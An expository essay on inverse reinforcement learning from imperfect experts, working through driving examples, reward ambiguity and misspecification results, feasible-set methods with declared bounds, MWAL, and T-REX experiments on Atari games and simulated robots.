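Here is the simplest case. At every decision, one action is good and earns a reward of 1, while the other is bad and earns 0. The choice has no effect on later decisions. The expert takes the good action 90% of the time, so with γ = 0.9 her return is

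0.9 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.9 × 10 = 9.

The odds of the good action are 9 to 1, so with α = 1 the fitted reward makes the good action better by ln 9, or about 2.2. The fitted random policy also takes the good action 90% of the time and scores 9. A learner that always takes the better action under the fitted reward scores 10, the maximum.

The learner doesn't need to know how error-prone the expert is. If it had assumed α = 5, it would have inferred a reward difference of 0.44 instead of 2.2, but still a higher reward for the good action. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this holds generally in the maximum entropy framework, where misjudging the expert's randomness amounts to rescaling the reward. But if the expert took the good action every time, no finite difference would fit her behaviour exactly, and the paper excludes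 fully deterministic experts from its framework.

The learner could also score 10 in this example without inferring a reward, by counting how often the expert took each action and copying the more common one. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of improvement and proves that a model that makes each choice as often as its experts do never beats the best of them. But a model that nearly always picks the most probable choice does beat a single expert whose mistakes are uniformly random.

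Zhang and colleagues also trained models to predict the next move in online chess games. One model trained on players rated up to 1,000 and another trained on players rated up to 1,300 both played at around 1,500 when the models nearly always chose the most probable move. The improvement came mostly from a small share of positions, where weak players are prone to blunder. But a model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not outperform those players. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a 1,000-rated player is much like a 1,500-rated player with added noise, but that a 1,500-rated player is not like a 2,000-rated player with added noise.

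When the expert makes only random slips in familiar situations, the learner can avoid them by copying the expert's most common action in each situation. An inferred reward is more useful when the situation is new or the expert usually chooses the wrong action.

### The driver in fog

Suppose a driver can either keep a long gap to the car ahead, which is the good action, or close the gap, which is the bad one. She faces ten equally common situations, which differ in traffic, light and weather and occur regardless of what she does. In nine of them, she keeps the long gap 90% of the time. In the tenth, fog, she tends to follow the tail lights in front and keeps the long gap only 40% of the time. On average, she keeps the long gap 85% of the time, for a return of 8.5.

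If the learner fits a separate reward for each situation, it infers that the long gap is better in the nine clear ones and always keeps the long gap there. In fog the expert closes up 60% of the time, so the learner infers that closing up is better and always does so. The learner is right 90% of the time and has a return of 9. It outperforms the expert overall, even though it is always wrong in fog and she is wrong there only 60% of the time.

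More recordings wouldn't help, because they would only confirm that she usually closes up in fog.

The learner's average is higher only if all mistakes are equally harmful. In ten decisions, one per situation, the expert makes an average of 0.9 mistakes in clear conditions and 0.6 in fog, while the learner makes one, always in fog. If a mistake in fog is more than 2.25 times as harmful as one elsewhere, the learner is worse than the expert. Following too closely in fog can cause a pile-up, so the real ratio could easily be higher. Someone who compared only the share of correct decisions, 85% for the expert and 90% for the learner, might choose the more dangerous driver.

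The noise model makes this kind of mistake harder to notice because it assumes that the expert errs less often when more is at stake. Real drivers don't always behave this way. Suppose a driver drifts over the line in 10% of the moments when she could, and brakes late in 10% of the moments when she could. The inferred reward would penalise both errors equally, even if one is a nuisance and the other causes crashes, so a learner that had to choose between them would be indifferent.

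The result changes if all ten situations share one reward. The learner then fits a single number, the advantage of a long gap over a short one. The expert keeps the long gap 85% of the time overall, so the fitted advantage is ln(0.85/0.15), or about 1.7. Because this is positive, the learner keeps the long gap everywhere, including in fog, and gets the full return of 10. The expert's behaviour in clear weather outweighs her habit in fog, which is fitted as noise because the model has no feature that could express it as a preference.

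But perhaps it was a preference. She may close up in fog on purpose, because she would rather keep the other car in sight. The recordings would be identical, and the shares of correct decisions would be:

| | Closing up in fog is a mistake | Closing up in fog is right |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 85% | 87% |
| Learner with a separate reward for each situation | 90% | 100% |
| Learner with one shared reward | 100% | 90% |

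The learner beats the expert's average in every case. Whether it handles fog correctly depends on whether the designers' features fit the truth about her aims, and these recordings can't settle that. (How far the problem extends beyond this example is the subject of a separate set of impossibility results.)

In effect, the features determine which patterns in the expert's behaviour the learner treats as aims and which as errors. With few features, the learner ignores both her bad habits and her good reasons for making exceptions. Adding features lets it represent those reasons, but it then also learns the bad habits as if they were goals. Replacing hand-picked features with a neural network doesn't remove this problem, because a network that can tell fog from clear weather is flexible enough to fit the ten situations separately.

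### Mistakes that many experts share

Using several experts helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose there are 20 experts and five possible actions, and that in each situation one expert knows the right action while the other 19 choose at random. The right action then comes up 24% of the time and each wrong one 19%, so a learner that picks the most common action is always right, even though each expert guesses in most situations. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) gives the condition that the experts' errors are uncorrelated.

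Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) tried the opposite case in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. Their task was to cross a grid with 20 portals, each leading from one cell to another. Each expert knew about one portal and behaved as if the other 19 didn't exist. As in the calculation above, each portal had one expert who understood it, but here the other experts ignored it instead of guessing.

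They fitted a maximum entropy model to the recordings and measured how far the truly best policy fell short of the optimum under the inferred reward. The ideal shortfall is 0, but it was 0.564 with one expert and still 0.550 with all 20. Adding experts who knew about more and more portals, up to one who knew them all, worked better but only reduced the shortfall from 0.594 to 0.330.

A second test used a small language model and arithmetic problems. Each of five experts could use one of five tools and made dummy calls in place of the other four. The maximum entropy model ranked a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one only 32% of the time, which is worse than chance. Kim and colleagues argue that this happened because fitting a model to make the data probable tends to give a high reward to whatever the experts did often, whether or not it was good.

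These results support Brown and colleagues' objection that standard IRL ties the learner's performance to the expert's by looking for a reward that justifies the demonstrations. They accept that maximum entropy methods can cope with limited, occasional lapses. The expert who is right 90% of the time is such a case, but the objection applies fully when the expert usually errs.

### How accurate the reward has to be

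The examples so far show that a learner can outperform its expert, but not when it is certain to. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) give a condition that guarantees it in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. They write the true reward as the inferred reward plus an error,

R*(s) = w·φ(s) + ε(s),

where the absolute values of the weights w add up to at most 1. The learner is certain to have a higher expected return than the average of the demonstrations if

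J(π*) − J(D) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ).

All returns use the true reward. J(π*) is the return of the best possible policy and J(D) is the average return of the demonstrations, so the left side is the expert's suboptimality gap. On the right, ε_Φ is the largest difference in any one feature total between the learner and the best policy. It is small if the learner behaves much like the best policy. The last term contains ‖ε‖∞, the largest error of the inferred reward in any state.

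The proof bounds the learner's suboptimality gap, which has two parts. The first is the difference in feature totals between the best policy and the learner's, multiplied by the weights, and the limit on the weights keeps it to at most ε_Φ. The second is the difference in the reward errors that the two policies accumulate. At worst, the true reward is higher than the inferred reward by ‖ε‖∞ in every state the best policy visits, and lower by the same amount in every state the learner visits. This adds 2‖ε‖∞ to the gap per step, or 2‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ) in total after discounting. If the expert's gap is larger than the sum of these two bounds, it is also larger than the learner's gap, so the learner outperforms the expert.

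The error in the inferred reward has to be small in every state, not just those the expert visited, because a strong optimiser may reach states she never did. If she never drove fast along the shoulder, for example, the recordings contain no direct evidence of how bad that is. If the inferred reward is too high there, the learner may drive that way.

In the first example the expert's return is 9 and the best is 10, so her gap is 1. (The theorem also covers rewards that depend on the action, as this one does.) Suppose ε_Φ is 0, a generous assumption that the learner already has the best policy's feature totals. With γ = 0.9 the condition becomes 1 > 20‖ε‖∞, so the error must stay below 0.05 on a scale where good and bad actions differ by 1. For an expert who is right 99% of the time, the gap is only 0.1 and the error must stay below 0.005.

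The discount factor cancels out in this example, and the permitted error in the reward is always half the expert's error rate. The condition is therefore hardest to meet when the expert is nearly optimal, because the learner can improve only slightly and the inferred reward must be more accurate. This is a drawback for driving, where people would mostly want to learn from good drivers.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a learner that fails it may still outperform the expert. Suppose the true rewards are 1 for the good action and 0 for the bad one, but the learner infers 0.6 and 0.4. The error is 0.4, eight times the limit. The learner still takes the good action every time and scores 10, because only the order of the two rewards matters. The worst case in the proof can't occur here because the learner and the best policy take the same actions, so errors in the inferred reward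 affect their estimated scores equally.

The learner with separate rewards in the fog example also fails the condition. The expert's gap there is 1.5, which allows a reward error of at most 0.075. But the learner's reward puts the two actions in the wrong order, so it must be off by at least 0.5 for one of them. The learner still outperforms the expert, with a return of 9 against 8.5.

A user also cannot check the condition in practice, because every term in it depends on the true reward or on the policy that is best under it. The condition is more useful as a list of what has to go right. It does not show how to get an accurate reward from poor demonstrations, a problem that Brown, Goo and Niekum address by using rankings of demonstrations.

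A worse expert leaves a wider margin for error in the inferred reward, but her choices are also weaker evidence of what the reward is. In the two-action example, suppose the learner picks whichever action the expert chose more often. If she is right 90% of the time, the learner has about a 0.03% chance of picking the wrong action after 11 observations. If she is right 55% of the time, that chance is still about 16% after 101 observations. An expert who is right half the time would leave a margin of 0.25, but her choices would contain no information about which action is good.

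## What imperfect behaviour can reveal about the reward

More recordings reduce the errors that come from chance, but they don't remove reward ambiguity, which arises when many different reward functions explain the same behaviour. Even the exact probability of every action the expert might take in every state may not be enough to determine her reward function.

### Different rewards for the same driving

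If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy has a return of zero, so every policy is optimal, and a learner that assumes an optimal expert can't rule this reward out. The same goes for a reward of 5 everywhere.

An imperfect expert can reveal more about the reward than a perfect one. Suppose a driver has three ways of getting past a parked truck and chooses them 66.5%, 24.5% and 9% of the time. If the noisy-expert model is right, with α = 1, the first way is worth 1 more than the second and 2 more than the third. A reward of zero no longer fits, because under it she would choose each way a third of the time. A perfect driver would always choose the first way, so her driving wouldn't show which of the other two is better if roadworks block the first.

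The reward is still partly ambiguous. Multiplying it by a positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. So does "shaping", which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ can be any function of the state. If Φ is 10 in the right lane and 0 elsewhere, and γ = 0.9, the driver gains 9 on entering the right lane, loses 1 for each further step in it and loses 10 on leaving. After discounting, these amounts add up to −10 if she starts in the right lane and 0 if she starts elsewhere, whatever she does next.

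A third kind of change, redistribution, applies when the reward depends on how an action turns out. Only the average over outcomes affects the return. If the car slides 10% of the time when she brakes on a wet road, a reward of 1 whether or not it slides is equivalent to a reward of 2 for a clean stop and −8 for a slide.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by some combination of these three changes. It also proves that a noisy expert's policy determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution, under both the action-based noise model and the causal maximum entropy model. If the model of the expert is right, this ambiguity doesn't affect the ranking of policies as long as the learner acts in the same environment with the same discount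 factor. If the expert is optimal, the learner can recover the best policy but may rank the others badly wrong.

### When the road changes

The two rewards for braking are equivalent on a wet road but not on ice. Suppose the car slides half the time on ice. Braking is still worth 1 under the first reward, but it is worth −3 under the second. If steering onto the shoulder is worth 0.5 under both, a learner with the first reward brakes and a learner with the second steers. Recordings from the wet road could not have shown which reward the driver had.

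Skalse and Abate give an example in which the rewards become exact opposites. On a slippery grid, an attempt to move right goes straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward could give 1 for each outcome. Another could give −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If both give the same amounts with the signs reversed for moves to the left, going right is better under either reward. If the grid dries out and every move goes straight, going left is better under the second reward.

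They prove that any change in the dynamics can cause this, even a tiny change in a single state. Some of the rewards that fit the old behaviour will differ from each other as much as two rewards can in the new environment. This weakens one of the main reasons for inferring a reward, which is that it should still apply when the driver switches to a loaded truck.

The result is a worst case, and a learner may well avoid the bad rewards. If it considers only rewards that depend on the current state, as Abbeel and Ng's learner does, the pair on the grid can't arise, but the true reward must then also depend only on the current state. Recordings from several environments also help, and a few drives on ice would settle the braking example.

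### Separating aims from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the earlier assumption that the learner knows how the expert's mistakes arise. They describe a person by a reward and a "planner", a function that turns a reward into a policy and contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The learner knows the policy and has to infer both the reward and the planner from it.

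Without further assumptions, any reward fits any behaviour, because the person's planner could ignore the reward and always produce the policy that the person follows. Whatever policy the learner adopts, its shortfall is therefore at least half of the worst possible under some reward that fits the behaviour.

The natural response is to prefer simple explanations, since a planner that ignores its reward sounds contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Here are some explanations of a driver who mostly drives well but sometimes brakes late:

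| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and drives as she does | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else |
| Tries to do well, with ordinary human lapses | Arriving safely and on time |
| Tries to do badly, with the same lapses | The same reward with its sign reversed |

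The first three need only a few lines of code on top of a program for the policy itself. No explanation can be much shorter than that, because any explanation also yields the policy: just run the planner on the reward. The fourth, which most people would accept, is probably longer, since it has to specify what counts as a lapse. People's biases are full of detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. (This part of their argument is a conjecture, which they support with evidence of this kind.)

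The last explanation, that the driver wants to crash but is consistently terrible at it, is the worrying one because a learner that accepted it would try to crash. It is about as simple as the sensible explanation and predicts the same driving everywhere, so recordings of driving on ice wouldn't help tell the two apart.

The result depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. They also find that measures that count running time don't solve the problem.

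People's confidence that the driver doesn't want to crash comes from what they already assume about each other. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs "normative assumptions" and argue that people must share some of them, because their judgements of each other's aims and mistakes often agree.

Evidence other than behaviour might also help. In one of their examples, a poker player calls a bet. She may want the money and have calculated that the odds favour her, or she may want her opponent to win and believe that he will because he seems confident. These opposite rewards lead to the same action through different calculations, so someone who could inspect the calculations, and who knew what each part stood for, could tell the rewards apart.

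### What a wrong assumption costs

Inference becomes possible again if we assume something about the expert's errors, as the noisy-expert model does. But that model is a crude description of people, so it is important to know how much a wrong assumption can distort the inferred reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the error in the inferred reward on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, the inferred reward ranks all policies as the true reward does, and at 1 it is effectively the opposite. A small error guarantees that a learner loses little by optimising the inferred reward instead of the true one.

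Taken together, their two papers give these results for the noisy-expert model, with unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the reward:

| What the learner gets wrong | Worst case |
|---|---|
| How random the expert is (α) | The ranking of policies is still right |
| The pattern of her errors, though the best actions are still her most frequent ones in every state | The best policy is still right, but the ranking of the others may not be |
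| Her discount factor, by any amount | The distance can reach at least 0.5 |
| The dynamics, by any amount | The distance can reach at least 0.5 |
| Her action probabilities, by any amount | The distance can come arbitrarily close to 1 |

A learner that assumes a perfect expert has no margin at all: Skalse and Abate prove that this model tolerates no form of error.

In the second row, the learner could outperform its expert, but it could do just as well by copying her most frequent actions. The driver in fog doesn't meet the condition.

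Discounting causes trouble because of shaping. Suppose a driver can go straight home or stop at a shop first. To any reward that fits her behaviour, we can add 99 for arriving at the shop and subtract 100 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later loss counts as 99, so the new reward fits equally well. If the learner plans with 0.98 instead, the loss counts as only 98, and the change makes the stop look 1 better. With amounts a thousand times larger, the difference is 1,000, which could outweigh everything else in the reward. Inferring the reward with the wrong discount factor causes the same kind of error, and Skalse and Abate note that estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

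In an example of the last row, a driver takes one of two actions 50.1% of the time. If the learner estimates 49.9%, it infers the opposite preference. This mistake does her almost no harm if she is close to indifferent, but she may instead care a lot and act very erratically, which would produce the same recordings.

These results show how large the error can be but don't establish its usual size. Skalse and Abate cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of the expert caused large errors in the reward, but less wrong models caused smaller ones. Improving the model is therefore still worthwhile, even if no improvement comes with a guarantee.

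### Limiting the errors instead of modelling them

Another approach works with the feasible reward set, which contains all rewards consistent with the demonstrations and the assumptions made about them. It doesn't select a single reward or model how errors arise.

Suppose there are three actions, A, B and C, whose rewards can't be negative and must add up to 1. An optimal expert always takes A. The feasible set then contains every reward under which A is at least as good as B and C, and the expert's choices don't show whether B or C is better. Now suppose a second expert always takes B and gets a return at most 0.1 below the best possible. B's reward must then be within 0.1 of A's, which the optimal expert's choices could not have shown. This rules out, for example, a reward of 1 for A and 0 for the others.

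Kim and colleagues credit a 2024 paper by Poiani and colleagues with showing that data from suboptimal experts can shrink the feasible set in this way. Poiani and colleagues still assume that one of the experts is optimal, an assumption that Kim and colleagues don't make.

In their method, each expert k comes with a declared bound εₖ on her suboptimality gap. Let d list the share of discounted time that a policy spends on each pair of state and action, and let r list the reward for each pair. The policy's return, scaled to an average per step, is then r·d. A reward is feasible if, for every expert,

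(the largest r·d that any policy can reach) − r·dₖ ≤ εₖ.

The largest return is the solution of a linear program, so the condition can be written as linear inequalities with one extra unknown per state. The learner keeps only the rewards that satisfy every expert's bound.

Adding an expert therefore never enlarges the set of feasible rewards. It shrinks the set when her gap under at least one of those rewards exceeds her bound. Another expert is most useful when she does things that no earlier expert did.

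Intersecting also keeps many bad experts from outweighing a good one. Suppose one expert takes the right one of two actions 99% of the time and has a bound of 0.01, while a thousand others always take the wrong one and have a bound of 1. No gap can exceed 1 on this scale, so the bad experts' bounds exclude no rewards. The good expert's bound still ensures that no feasible reward favours the wrong action by more than about 0.01. Kim and colleagues prove that a maximum entropy model can strongly favour the wrong action if there are enough bad experts, even when it treats them as noisier than the good one.

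### Two recovery theorems

Kim and colleagues measure how well the set recovers what an optimal expert would have revealed by asking how far the truly best policy can fall short of optimal under any reward in the set. They prove two limits on this mismatch. Both require that no bound excludes a reward in the target set that the method is meant to recover.

One theorem relies on experts who are close to optimal. The mismatch is at most an expert's bound plus the distance between her d and the best policy's d (the sum of the absolute differences). If she spends 95% of her time as the best policy does, the distance is 0.1, so with a bound of 0.02 the mismatch is at most 0.12. A weighted mixture of experts can replace the single expert, with their bounds averaged using the same weights.

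The other theorem allows every expert to be far from optimal, but it requires coverage instead, meaning that for each wrong reward, at least one expert must be able to rule it out. Suppose the aim is a mismatch of at most 0.05. A reward is then wrong if, under it, some policy beats the truly best one by more than 0.05. An expert declared to be within 0.30 of optimal rules out such a reward if the truly best policy beats her by at least 0.25 under it, because her total gap then exceeds 0.30. The theorem also requires nearly tight bounds. Under some reward for which the truly best policy is optimal, her gap must come within 0.05 of her bound. If someone had cautiously declared a bound of 0.60 for her, she would rule out nothing here.

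A finite number of experts can be enough, but nobody can check the condition for this from recordings because it refers to the best policy, which the learner is trying to find.

Neither theorem identifies a single reward. The constant reward always stays in the set, because every expert is optimal under it. So do some nearly constant rewards that favour bad driving. For example, we can mix one part of a reward under which the worst possible driving is best with nine parts of a constant reward. This shrinks every gap in reward to a tenth of its size, so none exceeds 0.1, and the mixture satisfies any bound of 0.1 or more. The worst driving is still best under the mixture, so a learner that fully optimised it would drive as badly as possible.

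The rule for choosing a reward from the set therefore matters as much as the set. Kim and colleagues choose the reward that maximises how far the experts' average return exceeds that of a baseline policy, which can be acting at random. They assume the baseline is much worse than the experts. This rule excludes the constant reward, under which the baseline does as well as the experts. Comparisons between experts can narrow the set further.

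The learner can also start from a prior guess at the expert's cost function (a cost is a reward with the sign reversed), as in Junca and Leiva's *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025). The expert need not be optimal. The learner looks for a cost function close to the guess, and a policy that is optimal for that cost function and does at least as well as the expert under it. If the guess has no weight, the problem reduces to a standard form of apprenticeship learning. The learner is compared with the expert on the inferred costs, so whether it outperforms her on the true costs still depends on how good the inferred ones are. Junca and Leiva also point out that the amount of data needed to estimate the whole feasible set grows so quickly with the number of states that this is infeasible for large problems.

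### Portals and tools

Kim and colleagues tested their method on the same portal task as the maximum entropy model, on a 20 by 20 grid. Each expert supplied 100 recorded runs of 40 steps, and every expert had a declared bound of 0.1. The table shows how far the truly best policy fell short under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps:

| Experts | Method | With 1 expert | With 20 experts |
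|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Each knows one portal | Declared bounds | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Expert k knows k portals | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Expert k knows k portals | Declared bounds | 0.428 | 0.002 |

The results with one portal per expert are more impressive because none of those experts was close to optimal. For each portal, one expert used it correctly, and her bound counted against rewards that strongly favoured ignoring it, no matter how many others walked past it.

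However, a constant reward would score a perfect 0 on this measure, so a low score doesn't show that a learner trained on the inferred reward would find the best route. Kim and colleagues didn't report how such a learner performed, so the experiment is evidence about the reward but not about whether a learner could outperform the experts.

The method also did better in the language-model test with five arithmetic tools. On average, its reward ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70.2% of the time, compared with 32.3% for the maximum entropy model. The method's rate was 63.7% with one expert and 75.2% with five.

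Part of this advantage probably came from the baseline, which was the correct answer with every tool replaced by the placeholder the experts wrote for tools they didn't know. Subtracting the baseline from the experts' answers cancels the placeholders and leaves the correct calls. The maximum entropy model had no such baseline.

The method's main limit is that someone has to supply the bounds. A bound is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, since no one can tell from recordings alone that a driver falls at most 0.1 short of the best possible driving. A bound that is too tight may exclude the true reward, and one that is too loose excludes very little. When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually while monitoring performance on validation data. But this requires a way to recognise good performance that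 doesn't come from the demonstrations.

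## Extra information that takes the learner past the expert

A bound on the expert's errors is hard to supply because someone has to quantify how far her driving falls short of the best possible. People usually know simpler facts, such as that collisions are bad or that Tuesday's drive went better than Monday's, even if they can't say by how much. These facts can be enough for a learner to outperform its expert, though whoever supplied them then deserves part of the credit.

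### Knowing which features are good

In the earlier example, policy A was fast and jerky, B was slow and smooth, and C did well on both speed and smoothness. Feature matching never found C because the learner had no way to know that these qualities are good. Syed and Schapire give it that knowledge by having the designers define each feature so that more of it is better, other things being equal. The true weights are still unknown, but none can be negative, and they add up to 1.

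Learning then becomes a game. The learner picks a policy or a mixture of policies, and an imaginary opponent picks the weights that make this choice look worst next to the expert. The learner wants the mixture ψ that achieves

v* = max over ψ of min over w of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E].

Here μ(ψ) and μ_E are the feature expectations of the mixture and the expert, and v* is the learner's advantage when both sides play optimally.

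The opponent's best move is to put all the weight on the feature where the learner's advantage is smallest. In the example, the expert's totals are (0.5, 0.5). Policy A beats the expert by 0.5 on speed but trails by 0.5 on smoothness, so the opponent puts all the weight on smoothness. Policy B leads on smoothness and trails on speed by the same amounts, and an even mixture of A and B only matches the expert on both features. Policy C is ahead by 0.3 on both, so it beats the expert by 0.3 whatever the weights are. No other choice can guarantee a larger advantage, because C has the highest return available under equal weights, 0.8 against the expert's 0.5.

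The learner can always at least match the expert. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, v* is the same if the opponent chooses the weights first. The learner can then respond with the best policy for those weights, which does at least as well as the expert.

Syed and Schapire's algorithm, MWAL (multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning), approximates the solution by playing the game many times:

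1. Give every feature the same weight.
2. Have the planner compute the best policy under the current weights, and work out that policy's feature expectations.
3. Shrink every weight, more strongly for features on which the policy compares well with the expert, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, and return a mixture that uses each round's policy equally often.

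In the example, the planner starts with equal weights and returns C. C beats the expert by the same amount on both features, so the weights stay equal and the planner returns C in every round.

With enough rounds and demonstrations, the learner's return is very likely to be at least the expert's plus v*, minus a tolerance ε. Unlike the guarantee for feature matching, this one sets no upper limit on the learner's return. The bound on the number of rounds grows with log k, where k is the number of features, instead of k log k. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, both bounds are about 11,000 rounds with 15 features, but with 1,000 features the new bound is about 28,000 and the old one is more than a million.

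Syed and Schapire tested MWAL on the simulated highway where feature matching had reproduced two experts' collision rates exactly. The features were speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. With the bad expert, which drove slowly and tried to crash, the MWAL learner drove at medium speed, hit nothing and never left the road. With the fast expert, the learner drove as fast as the expert but cut collisions from 1.1 to 0.5 per second.

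That is a large improvement, but 0.5 collisions a second is still very bad driving. The fast expert already drives at top speed and stays on the road, so no policy can beat it on those two features. v* is therefore 0, and the theorem doesn't guarantee even the drop to 0.5. A learner that slowed down to avoid the remaining collisions would do worse than the expert if speed were all that mattered, and the guarantee has to hold in that case too.

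The bad expert's demonstrations seem to have contributed nothing. Syed and Schapire also ran MWAL without an expert, by setting the expert's feature totals to zero, and the resulting policy again drove at medium speed without colliding or leaving the road. The useful information was in the signs of the features. Syed and Schapire acknowledge that a learner with a positive v* ignores the expert to some extent.

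The designer therefore has to get the sign of each feature right. If speed and smoothness were both bad, C would fall 0.3 short of the expert under equal weights. A designer who is unsure can include each feature twice, once with its sign reversed, so that the weights can favour either direction, but this removes the gain. C is 0.3 ahead on speed and therefore 0.3 behind on negative speed, where the opponent now puts all the weight. The learner's only safe choice is to match the expert exactly, which it does by mixing A and B as before.

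A single doubtful feature reduces v* to 0. Suppose the designers are sure about speed but not about smoothness, so the learner has to match the expert's smoothness of 0.5. It could still gain a lot of speed by following C on 62.5% of drives and A on the rest, for totals of (0.875, 0.5). But the opponent can weight smoothness and its negative equally, which gives every policy a return of zero, so the theorem no longer guarantees any gain.

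### Ranking the demonstrations

Signs help only if someone has a list of features. A learner that works from raw video usually has no such list, but a person can still watch two recordings and say which went better. Brown and colleagues use such rankings in a method called T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation). A neural network learns to assign a reward to each state so that higher-ranked recordings get higher totals, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm then optimises that reward. The method doesn't require a record of the expert's actions.

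Take a pair in which recording j ranks above recording i, and let R(i) and R(j) be the totals that the network gives them. The predicted probability that j is the better one is

exp(R(j)) / (exp(R(i)) + exp(R(j))),

and the loss for the pair is minus the logarithm of this probability. If the network puts j ahead by 1, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it puts j behind by 1, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training makes the average loss over all pairs as small as possible. (Developers of language models train reward models with the same pairwise loss, using people's comparisons of two answers.)

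T-REX learns a reward that fits a ranking of the demonstrations, rather than one that makes them all look good, and optimising such a reward can lead the learner to outperform the best demonstration. Suppose three recordings show a robot covering 1, 2 and 3 metres, with the longest ranked highest. A reward for every metre covered fits this ranking, and a learner that optimises it will try to go farther than 3 metres. But a reward that peaks at 3 metres fits the ranking just as well. The ranking doesn't determine which of these rewards the network learns, so whether it extrapolates correctly has to be tested by experiment.

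In their follow-up paper, on a method called D-REX, Brown and colleagues show theoretically that rankings reduce reward ambiguity, because a ranking can supply the order of the options a perfect expert never takes, which her choices don't reveal. They prove that a complete ranking of all policies leaves a set of feasible rewards no larger than the one left by knowing the best policy. Any strict ranking also rules out the constant reward, which no bound on the experts' errors could exclude.

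When the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison rules out all the weights on one side of a plane. A random comparison removes about half of the remaining wrong rewards, so seven random comparisons should remove more than 99%. Brown and colleagues point out that nobody can draw comparisons at random in this way. Recordings from a single expert also tend to resemble each other, so a new comparison may rule out few additional rewards.

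### Games, crowd workers and novices

The experts in the main T-REX tests were game-playing agents whose training Brown and colleagues had stopped early. For each of eight Atari games, they took 12 recordings from different stages of training and ranked them by score. They hid the score and the number of lives from the reward network because it might otherwise have learned just to read the score.

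Twelve recordings make only 66 pairs, so for most games T-REX cut them into snippets of 50 to 100 observations and trained on 6,000 pairs of snippets. Each pair was labeled by which full recording ranked higher. These labels are often wrong, since a worse recording can contain stretches of good play. The snippet from the better recording also never started earlier in the game than the other snippet, which encouraged rewards that rise as the game progresses.

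In another test, crowd workers watched pairs of the same recordings and chose the better one. The table shows both sets of results:

| Game | Best demonstration | Learner, ranking by score | Accuracy of workers' ranking | Learner, ranking by workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 2.5 |
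| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

When the demonstrations were ranked by score, the learner beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. This is the stronger kind of outperformance, but the figures come from the best of three training runs, and a user who couldn't see the score couldn't be sure which run was best.

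An earlier method by Ibarz and colleagues used about 3,400 comparisons made during training, but beat its best demonstration in only three of nine games. However, its demonstrations were much better, so they were harder to beat.

The learner scored zero on Hero. The player has to find a way through a maze while blowing up walls, rescuing people and destroying enemies, and Brown and colleagues suspect that the game was too complex for the reward to extrapolate. *SPLASH!* (2025), a later paper, adds that different sections of a long task are hard to compare. A snippet from the third room of a maze may look nothing like one from the first, so knowing which recording was better overall is little help in judging which snippet contains better play.

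Results were similarly split when the demonstrations came from novice human players. The learner beat the best human demonstration in three of five games, scoring 6,869 against 875 in Q*bert, 1,092 against 470 in Space Invaders and 20,000 against 4,210 in Video Pinball. It scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best human scored 2,600, and 551 in Ms Pacman, below the human average of 818. Both of those games involve navigating a maze.

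T-REX also improved on poor demonstrations of simulated robots learning to move forward, but partly by refining what the expert was already doing. In the worst recordings of one robot, HalfCheetah, it crawled no further than 12.5 units. The learner crawled in much the same way but faster, and covered 46.9 units. An agent trained on the true reward covered 199. With a four-legged robot called Ant, the best recording in one set covered 54.6 units, but the learner covered only 7.3 because its learned reward didn't follow the true one closely enough.

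### How good the ranking has to be

Brown and colleagues tested the effect of ranking errors by swapping neighbouring recordings of a one-legged robot, the Hopper, in the ranking. T-REX performed well until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. The crowd workers made more mistakes than that in most games, but the learner still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight. The workers' accuracy doesn't fully explain the results. In Beam Rider they were right only 63% of the time, and the learner did slightly better than with the true ranking. In Enduro they were right 59% of the time, and the learner scored almost no points.

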